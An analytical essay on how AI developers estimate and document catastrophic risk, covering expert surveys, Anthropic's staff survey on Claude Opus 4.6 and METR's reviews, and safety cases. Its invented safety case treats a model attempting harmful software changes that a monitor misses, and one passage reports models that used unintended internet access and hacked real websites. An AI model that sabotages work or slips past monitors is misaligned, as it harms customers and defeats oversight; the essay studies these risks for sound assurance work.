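Averaging has the same limitation. If panel C reports its average of 1.8 instead of relying on one member, the squared error falls from an expected 0.12 to 0.04, but the remaining 0.04 comes from bias, which averaging does not reduce. Asking more people works well when their mistakes are unrelated, but less well when they have read the same documents, attended the same meetings and own shares in the same company, since they may then all err in the same direction.

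The equation also gives the same penalty to an estimate that is 0.4 too low as to one that is 0.4 too high. A panel with a small mean squared error can therefore still be the wrong one to trust if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Experts who agree that an event is "likely" may turn out to disagree when they put a number on it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability terms to avoid this ambiguity. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

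*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the terms that way. Its 223 participants, volunteers from a university community, read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability its writers had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, while another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

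A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the sentences included a numerical range, the medians fell to 24% and 17%. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%.

The table of definitions helped much less. For the four main terms, access to the table raised the share of participants' ranges that were fully consistent with the IPCC's definitions from 6% to only 13.5%. Readers will probably also misinterpret terms that developers define in an appendix.

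The researchers' rewording of some sentences may have exaggerated the confusion over the negative terms. They had rewritten four of the six sentences containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and three of those had a double negative, such as a statement that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and a later survey had similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses to that survey, from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended.

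Budescu recommends printing a numerical range beside the word every time, narrowing the range when the evidence allows, and changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues tested such definitions on the Australian and British samples, about 40% of readings matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain comes with a loss of information, because ordinary usage is less extreme. If "very unlikely" covers a wider range, more readers will interpret it correctly but learn less from it.

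Specialists who read AI risk reports may interpret terms like "very unlikely" more consistently than the public does. But a reader may still take "very unlikely" to mean 17% when the developer meant 1%, and neither will notice. Stating a probability range in the same sentence avoids this with almost no extra effort.

A numerical probability doesn't help if the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, where two readers may disagree because they have different ideas of what counts as large. They advise authors to define the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. Several AI frameworks have the same problem because they don't define "meaningful uplift".

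### Asking experts in rounds

Structured elicitation asks experts for private estimates before and after they share their reasons. Sharing reasons lets them correct one another's misunderstandings. Getting private estimates before they talk as well as after reduces the risk that they follow the most senior or most confident person in the room.

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe one such procedure, named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names. The experts explain their reasoning, exchange evidence and agree on what the question means. Each then privately revises their estimates or leaves them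 unchanged. The facilitator combines these final estimates, usually by averaging them.

Suppose four experts estimate the probability that a model will complete a research project unaided by the end of March, and answer 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. In the discussion, the expert who said 60% describes a new tool that the others haven't used. The one who said 5% had assumed that the model would have no internet access, but the question allows it. Their second estimates are 15%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The average has barely moved, from about 24% to 26%, but the group has corrected a misreading and shared useful evidence. The narrower spread alone does not show that the estimates are better, because a group can converge on a wrong answer.

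The Delphi method is an older procedure in which the experts usually don't meet. A facilitator circulates their anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds, and the experts revise their answers each time. A 2015 review, *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, describes the weaker social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. This could matter inside an AI company, where a junior researcher may hesitate to tell executives who want to release a model that it is dangerous. But extra rounds take time, so a developer that uses them has to start before the release decision is due.

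Both procedures can give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model", a published method of structured expert elicitation listed in *Review of SEE guidelines*, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. Experts earn a high weight if their stated ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative.

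For example, three experts put the probability of an event at 2%, 10% and 30%. Equal weights give an average of 14%. If their results on the test questions give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.2%. The weighting roughly halves the estimate, so the choice of test questions can change the result substantially.

A short test also only weakly separates good experts from poor ones. Suppose experts answer ten questions, giving for each a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. An expert whose ranges contain the answer 90% of the time in the long run still has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. An overconfident expert, whose ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time, has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right.

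### Does structure make the estimates more accurate?

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure remotely in a case study on natural resource management. Pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones. The discussion round helped remove ambiguity from the wording and improved the estimates further.

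Arithmetic guarantees part of the advantage of pooling. Panel C's average had a squared error of 0.04, while its members' squared errors averaged 0.12. The decomposition shows that the squared error of a group's average can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors, though it can exceed the best member's, and nobody knows in advance who that is. The improvement after discussion is a more useful finding because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. If the experts had persuaded one another of something false, the second round would have been worse than the first.

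The evidence is harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Researchers could score the estimates about natural resources because they could find out the answers, but there are no past AI catastrophes to score against. Waiting doesn't help much either. If one expert puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is about 90% on the first view and 99% on the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence about which expert was right.

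A developer can ask experts test questions about events in the near future, such as whether a model will complete a certain project by June or how much a new tool will speed up a team. The answers would reveal which experts are habitually overconfident. But skill at forecasting a model's performance over three months may not carry over to forecasting how a society or a determined attacker will respond to it. For unprecedented harms, structured elicitation can still reduce misunderstandings, keep the first answers independent and reveal how much experts disagree. The claim that it also makes the final probability more accurate rests on an analogy with questions whose answers can be checked.

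### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, a capability that was then one of its thresholds for stronger protections. Its automated tests could no longer rule this out. On one internal set of research tasks, for example, the model scored 0.613, above the 0.6 that the designers had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

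Anthropic asked respondents whether it was more than 50% likely that three months of improvements to the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. This time the company included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, because the heaviest users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

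| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement is already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted only the five people who had not answered "unlikely". According to the company, several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their answer to this question. For instance, some had said that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had sped up their own work very little. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

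In its risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". But one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR then prepared a second version of the review, assuming Anthropic would correct the statement.

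That second version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), draws on the survey questions and on summaries of the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic shared privately. METR objected mainly to the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", because someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. METR also doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately, given its experience running randomised trials on AI and programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical about people who had spent little time with the model and had to guess how much tools might improve it.

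METR classed the survey's remaining problems as minor. These included the small sample and the framing. The survey's title referred to the stricter safeguards at stake, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". The selective follow-up could also have made staff feel pressure to give a reassuring answer, though METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case.

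Following up with only one side can distort a result even without any pressure. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees believe a model can replace a researcher and 70 do not, and that a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. At first, 27 + 7 = 34 people answer yes and 63 + 3 = 66 answer no. If the company contacts only the 34, the seven who misread the question will switch to no, but the three who answered no by mistake will go uncorrected. The company will report 27 believers instead of 30. Here that is slightly closer to the truth than 34, so following up was still worthwhile, but the remaining error always makes the model look less capable, and contacting everyone would remove it.

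Anthropic had a good reason to check inconsistent answers, but that reason applies to answers on both sides. An employee who answered "unlikely" while reporting an enormous productivity gain would also have been worth contacting. Staff estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

That range does not measure noise, because respondents were not all judging the same work, as they would in a noise audit. Anthropic asked people about their own work, so a researcher with easily automated tasks and a colleague with difficult ones could give very different answers and both be right. The question about replacement also concerned each respondent's own field.

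### What 16 answers can establish

Even if all 16 people had clearly answered "unlikely", and Anthropic had chosen them at random from a large workforce, the result would have been compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about one in six staff believing that the model could replace a researcher. If a share p of all staff believed this, the chance of finding no dissenter among 16 would be (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 17%.

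If the one person whose answer is missing dissented, the upper bound rises from 17% to about 26%. For the first answers, when five of the 16 people dissented, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 59%. Anthropic selected the sample deliberately, so none of these bounds strictly applies.

More respondents would narrow the range. A random sample of 59 without a dissenter would bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 would bring it below 1%. But these figures measure how many staff hold an opinion, not whether it is correct. If all 299 thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the company would have had unanimous support for concluding that the risk was very low, even though none of them believed that. This helps to explain why METR treated the coarse answers as a more serious flaw than the small sample.

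METR found two further gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for dangerous automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted the company to argue for it explicitly. Second, an AI system might be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

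METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any of the sciences in question. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic also didn't have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. The survey can therefore be flawed even if the conclusion was correct. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, took a similar view at the time of the release. He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections but that its system for deciding had broken down, although he considered other developers' systems worse.

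### A better survey

METR recommends letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)". It also asks for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. The description matters because some of the staff's experience in February was with earlier versions of the model.

An invented comparison shows how much the percentages add. Ten employees at one company answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 40% and 60%, while ten at another all answer 40%. In Anthropic's format, the first company would have nine answers of "unlikely" and one dissenter, and the second would look safer because all ten answers would be "unlikely". Yet the average probability is about 12% at the first company and 40% at the second. The first company should also publish its median, 3%, because the gap between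 the median and the average shows that a few people are far more worried than the rest. Those people may have misread the question or know something the others don't.

A redesigned survey could begin with a neutral title and a question that two readers would interpret alike, such as "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that by 31 May this model could complete three months of an entry-level researcher's assignments to the standard your team normally accepts?" The developer would specify the assignments, how much human help is allowed and what tools the model may use. The developer would also ask how much AI is speeding up the company's research as a whole, because Anthropic's research threshold now concerns that pace and questions only about replacing junior staff would not measure it.

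The developer could draw respondents at random from two groups, heavy users and everyone else, and report the groups separately. This would deal with Anthropic's worry about both kinds of respondent. Each respondent would first estimate the probability for their own field. All of them would then judge the same five records of the model attempting long research tasks, so that part of the survey would serve as a noise audit. A few questions about results due within weeks would show who tends to be overconfident.

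After everyone had answered privately, a facilitator would circulate the answers and reasons anonymously, and everyone would answer again. The developer would not need to follow up separately with people who gave alarming answers, because everyone would get the same chance to reconsider. The developer would publish both rounds and count missing answers as missing, so readers could see how many people changed their minds and in which direction.

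Anthropic set no threshold for its survey in advance, though it expected that a model capable of replacing researchers would get many positive answers across most fields. A developer could decide beforehand that a median answer above 5%, or any single answer above 25%, triggers a fuller investigation. These figures are illustrations, and choosing thresholds involves a value judgement about missed dangers and false alarms. But setting them before the answers arrive makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

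None of this corrects an error that the whole staff shares, so METR also wants developers to report measurements that don't depend on anyone's impression of a model, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on different research inputs. If those figures jump while the staff still think little has changed, the developer should doubt the survey results.

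## Recording the reasoning so that others can check it

METR could challenge Anthropic's survey because METR had the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. A reader who had only the conclusion, that the risk was "very low", could not have tested it. A decision record, which people write while they are deciding, keeps this material. Most guidance on how to write one comes from older fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys every stage of managing AI risk from planning to mitigation, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the work manageable.

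### What the record should contain

In this invented case, a company has built a model that edits software, and customers want it to work on their servers overnight. The record has nine entries, in this order:

1. The question and the options. The company is deciding whether the model may change customers' software without a person approving each change. It could allow this for every customer, allow it for a few, or keep human approval.
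2. The decision standard and its date. On 1 March, before testing begins, the company writes that it will go ahead for every customer only if it expects fewer than two harmful changes to take effect in six months.
3. The evidence for and against. The model attempts two harmful changes in 10,000 test tasks. A monitoring program stops 980 of 1,000 harmful changes that engineers plant.
4. The claim that each item supports. The monitoring result supports a claim about how many harmful changes will get through, but not about how often the model will attempt them.
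5. The assumptions on which the conclusion depends. One is that the planted changes resemble those the model would make.
6. Dissent and the answer to it. An engineer doubts that assumption. The project leader replies that colleagues copied the planted changes from real incidents.
7. Who decided. The head of product did, on the advice of the security team.
8. What would reverse the decision. The company will stop if two harmful changes get through, or if the monitor stops fewer than 90% of them in a later test.
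9. When the decision lapses. It lapses after six months, or earlier if the company replaces the model or the monitor.

The date lets readers check that the company set its limit before it saw the results. The eighth entry discourages vague reasons, because a company that gives a vague reason will struggle to name a result that would change its decision.

### How a safety case links evidence to a conclusion

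For a serious risk, the evidence, claims and assumptions need more structure, which a safety case provides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that both AI companies and governments could use them.

A claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why evidence or smaller claims make a larger claim true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates a measurement from what it means. In the example, engineers measured that the monitor stopped 980 of 1,000 planted changes. The company wants to conclude that the monitor will stop 98% of the model's own harmful changes, which follows only if the two kinds of change are alike. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a sideclaim and want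 it written out, because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

The company's safety case has six claims:

| Name | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The company expects fewer than two harmful changes to take effect in six months | The claims about attempts, monitor and workload |
| Attempts | The model attempts a harmful change in 2 of every 10,000 tasks | Two attempts in 10,000 test tasks |
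| Realism | The model behaves in tests as it does in real work | Logs from supervised jobs look like the test logs |
| Monitor | The monitor stops 98% of harmful changes | It stopped 980 of 1,000 planted changes |
| Likeness | The planted changes resemble the model's own | Engineers copied them from real incidents |
| Workload | Customers will assign 100,000 tasks in six months | Signed contracts |

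At that workload, the company expects 20 attempts. The monitor misses 2% of them, so the company expects 0.4 harmful changes to take effect, well below the limit of two.

Reviewers challenge a safety case with defeaters, which are reasons that a step in the argument might fail. Engineers often deal with them informally and correct the argument as they go. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety cases, recommends recording each defeater and the response to it in the case itself. Under this method, reviewers must either refute a defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt that poses negligible risk.

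Suppose a reviewer objects that two attempts in 10,000 tasks may have been luck. The company calculates that the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6.3 in 10,000. At that rate there would be 63 attempts, and the monitor would miss 1.26 of them. That is still below two, so the company has answered the objection.

The reviewer then reads the engineer's dissent about the planted changes and tests it by asking the model to write 200 harmful changes. The monitor stops only 140 of them, or 70%. The claim that the planted changes resemble the model's own has failed, so the 98% figure no longer applies to the model's changes. At a 30% miss rate, the company should expect six of 20 attempted harmful changes to take effect, which is three times its limit.

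The failure also invalidates the company's answer to the first objection, because that answer relied on the 98% figure. If the model attempts 63 harmful changes and the monitor misses 30%, about 19 take effect. Nobody would notice this without a record of how the company answered the objection. The claims about attempts, realism and workload are unaffected, so the company can look for a narrower conclusion. With a limit of 10,000 tasks, it would expect at most 6.3 attempts, of which at most 1.89 would take effect. It could offer the service to a few customers while it improves the monitor.

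Some claims matter much less to the conclusion. If the monitor had worked as claimed, customers could have assigned almost five times as many tasks before the company reached its limit. Reviewers with little time should therefore check the monitor before the contracts.

### Putting a number on confidence

The company's original estimate of 0.4 harmful changes holds only if its argument is right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to allow for the chance that it is wrong:

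overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose a wrong argument would lead to six harmful changes. If the company is 90% confident in the argument, it should expect 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.96 harmful changes and can go ahead, but at 70% confidence it should expect 2.08 and cannot go ahead.

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate P from confidence in the individual claims. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve of them for NASA by reproducing the inventors' examples where they could and then varying the inputs. Nine gave implausible results. The other three did not pass either, because two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third had one that was unsuitable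 for the test.

In one example, a system's safety depends on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the technique lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An analyst who was almost certain the list was incomplete would still have concluded that the system was probably safe. Techniques that average confidence across claims give different results depending on how the analyst divides the claims. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the analyst splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system hasn't changed.

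The inventors mostly supported their techniques with a single worked example. One group ran an experiment in which 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as the students' own answers differed when they rated the same argument twice. But the researchers used the same answers to set up the technique and to test it. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy itself.

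Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation should come last. Reviewers should first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with every defeater. An argument that relies on a hazard list nobody believes would fail at that stage. They consider the averaging example contrived, because evidence split into ten parts should give less confidence in each part. They have also stopped recommending their own earlier method for general use. It multiplied the confidence in all the claims, so twenty independent claims at 95% would give only 36% for the conclusion.

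This reply removes the known counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway also want controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a technique's answers are right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the Assurance 2.0 method to AI, describes the same dispute. Until that evidence exists, a confidence calculation is better for finding the weakest claim in an argument than for deciding whether to release a model.

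### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

Defeaters help only if somebody looks for them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

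That inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that they gathered old design documents to show the aircraft was safe and did not look for gaps in its safety.

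Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, gave more detail in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The manufacturers wrote the entire safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

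Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but it could not rule out a rare combination of faults. Those years also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that should have caused alarm. The same caution applies to an AI model's record in public use, which METR counted in favour of Claude Opus 4.6. A few months of use can reveal a common fault, but not how the model would behave in a situation that has not yet arisen.

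Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that whoever wrote them would examine how a system could fail instead of setting out to prove it safe. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. In the inquiry's view, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

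That is a judgement about one accident, made with hindsight. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry. A later paper, *Safety Cases*, still treats it as an open question which research methods could produce such evidence. A developer that adopts safety cases therefore relies more on engineers' experience than on controlled tests.

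### The FDA's structured format

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its decisions about medicines in a simpler format, a benefit-risk framework with four headings: the condition, existing treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. A final summary explains how the evidence and uncertainties led to the decision, according to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2020). The trade publication Pink Sheet, in *FDA’s Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Framework To Come Online In FY 2014*, reported that the summary would also explain how reviewers had resolved their disagreements.

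The headings bring benefits and alternatives into the record, both of which a safety case can leave out. A drug with severe side effects may be acceptable for a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but not for a mild one that has several. Pink Sheet's *Benefit-Risk Math* describes how large drug companies pressed the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. The agency changed its framework but kept its basic approach.

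Some evidence suggests that the framework makes decisions clearer. A consultant's evaluation concluded that it communicated the reasoning behind the FDA's decisions, though drug companies and other outside users found the summaries informative but hard to locate (Pink Sheet, *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*). A separate review of how the FDA uses evidence from patients, however, found that the agency's documents did not always show whether reviewers had considered that evidence (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Should Explain How It Uses Patient Experience Data*). FDA staff said they still needed to make completed assessments clearer and more consistent (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, *Characterizing the FDA's Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment*, 2020).

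Users' opinions do not show that outsiders can retrace a decision. A stronger test would present the same decision to two groups, only one of which has the framework, and ask each group which evidence the decision depended on. When Pink Sheet's *Benefit-Risk Frameworks May Be Coming To US FDA Advisory Committees* appeared, the FDA published completed frameworks only for products it had approved, so outsiders could not use them to check whether it had refused one drug for a weakness that it accepted in another.

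### What Anthropic requires of its risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers some of the nine entries well and others hardly at all:

| Entry in the record | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Question and options | An explanation of whether benefits justify the risks, but no list of rejected options |
| Dated standard | Thresholds in the policy itself, with a dated log of changes |
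| Evidence for and against | Test results, other evidence and "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Claim each item supports | Reasoning for each threat model, but no link from each item to a claim |
| Assumptions | Any other material considerations, but no separate list of assumptions |
| Dissent and the answer | Internal feedback for the company's leaders, with no duty to publish it |
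| Who decided | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What would reverse the decision | Nothing |
| When it lapses | A new report every three to six months, but no expiry date for the decision |

These are minimum requirements, and a report can exceed them, as the August report did with its numbered claims and list of limitations. The most serious gaps concern internal dissent and the conditions for reversing a judgement. Anthropic sends internal criticism to its chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public may never learn that an expert inside the company objected, or how the company answered. And if the company doesn't state what would reverse its judgement, readers cannot tell whether a surprising new test result should change the company's mind.

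The dated log helps a reader verify that Anthropic's current wording of the research threshold took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. However, the reader cannot tell from the log which results the company had already seen.

The policy is stronger on past decisions, which the nine entries do not cover. Each report must describe any departure from the safeguards in the previous report and any goal that Anthropic missed. If Anthropic began using a powerful model internally between reports, it must also explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This last requirement would work better with a record made at the time of the decision, because otherwise the reviewer has to reconstruct what people knew.

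In an earlier review of this kind, in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy. For instance, it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, which can make a model look less capable than it is. The disclosure was valuable because few outsiders could have discovered these lapses themselves. It was limited because the company also judged its own lapses, and found that all of them posed minimal risk.

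Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Under its policy, this check does not cover "substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave criticised military audits for the same limitation, because an auditor can confirm that every document exists without noticing that the main argument is wrong. Separate external reviewers assess the quality of Anthropic's arguments.

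### Reasons written afterwards and reasons left out

A complete record written after the decision can still mislead. Haddon-Cave agreed with two safety engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that it is counterproductive to "reverse engineer" a safety case that should have existed when the system was developed. An author who knows the outcome can select the evidence that supports it, and readers cannot tell which of the stated reasons the decision-makers had at the time.

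People sometimes find a better argument after they have decided, so late reasons should still be accepted. Dating each reason largely prevents readers from mistaking late ones for the original ones. If the software company adds in June that it can undo any harmful change within an hour, that may be a good reason to continue, but the date shows that it was not among the reasons recorded in March. The company should keep the March version unchanged and add the new reason separately.

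A date only shows when a record was written, though. An executive may have already made the decision and then asked staff to write a record that reached the same conclusion. Fixing the standard and the reversal conditions before testing gives some protection, because an executive who dislikes the results must then override or change a written commitment, and either step leaves a trace.

Publication can also make people less candid, because a researcher who expects journalists, competitors and lawyers to read a document may soften an objection or make it only in conversation. Anthropic says it wants its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". It lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. These protections do more for someone who believes the company has broken its rules than for someone who merely thinks a probability in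 a draft is too low.

One way to protect candour is to keep a full internal record and publish each objection without its author's name. Anthropic already shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version left out something important. But an audience that large may also discourage candour, and a distinctive objection can identify its author even without a name. Publication can also improve a record, since people tend to check a calculation more carefully when they know others will test it.

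A company could measure how much candour it is losing by having a facilitator collect private probability estimates from the experts before drafting begins, as in structured elicitation, and later compare them with the published conclusion. If the experts' median estimate was 15% and the report describes the risk as "very unlikely", meaning less than 10%, the drafters should have to explain the change.

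## Opening the reasoning to outside reviewers

The evidence that would let the public check a judgement about AI risk can be dangerous to publish. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. To check that figure, an outsider would need the test questions, the answers that got through and a description of how the filters work. All of this would also help someone trying to build a weapon. Competitors could use the description to copy the filters, and if the test used real conversations, publishing them would expose customers' private data.

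Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, but the company promises to mark every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company removed commercially sensitive text when it thought the public would gain too little from reading it. A company that makes this choice alone weighs its own commercial interest against other people's interest in checking its work.

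There are four main ways to open a developer's reasoning to outsiders:

| Method | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can test every published step and repeat calculations from the published data | Whether the developer left something out |
| Redacted publication | Anyone can test the visible steps | Steps that rely on hidden evidence, and whether the redactions were necessary |
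| Reviewer with full access | The reviewer can test the hidden steps and judge the redactions | The public cannot repeat the reviewer's work |
| Regulator with power to demand documents | Officials can compare public statements with internal records that the developer would rather not share | Whether the conclusion is right, unless the officials have the expertise to judge it |

None of these methods reliably uncovers a problem the developer has not noticed. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective check, so a reviewer who had read every earlier internal report would not have learned of these incidents.

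### How METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Five days later it published a report arguing that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text on 11 February, including the passages it proposed to hide from the public. It also shared a draft of its internal review. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, through a shared chat channel and comments on the document.

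METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR updated the review to match. It submitted both versions for Anthropic's approval on 4 March and published them on 12 March.

METR applied four tests to the redactions. Anthropic's policy now asks external reviewers to use the same four:

| Test | What the reviewer considers | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
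| Scope | How much the company hid, and what kind of material | Five passages |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons are accurate | Broadly yes, but METR would have added "operational security" to the one redaction labelled as public safety |
| Balance | Whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in transparency | Yes for all five, though Anthropic could have revealed part of one passage at little cost |
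| Materiality | Whether the hidden text affects any disagreement with the report | The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions |

When a developer withholds material from reviewers, the material's importance to the developer's argument matters more than its length. A developer could withhold forty pages of computer code without weakening its argument, or withhold the one number on which the whole argument depends.

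METR also graded 15 of the report's claims on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It rated the presentation of evidence sufficient for 14 claims, and this grade did not apply to the other. It rated the reasoning sufficient for eight claims and found significant issues with it in seven. METR agreed with ten claims, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from Anthropic's tests.

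METR accepted the main conclusion but found fault with nearly half of the reasoning, and a single overall grade would not have shown both. It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on the survey of 16 staff to limit its estimate of the model's abilities. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A poor argument can escape METR's worst grade if other evidence supports its conclusion, because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. This weakness became clearer in METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR wrote that without the other evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if Anthropic's answers had fallen short. It also wrote that the report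 did not adequately support its conclusion, but gave no grade for this. A separate grade for whether a report supports its conclusion without other evidence would avoid the problem.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the March review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends reading the first version of its review, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. METR published both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed.

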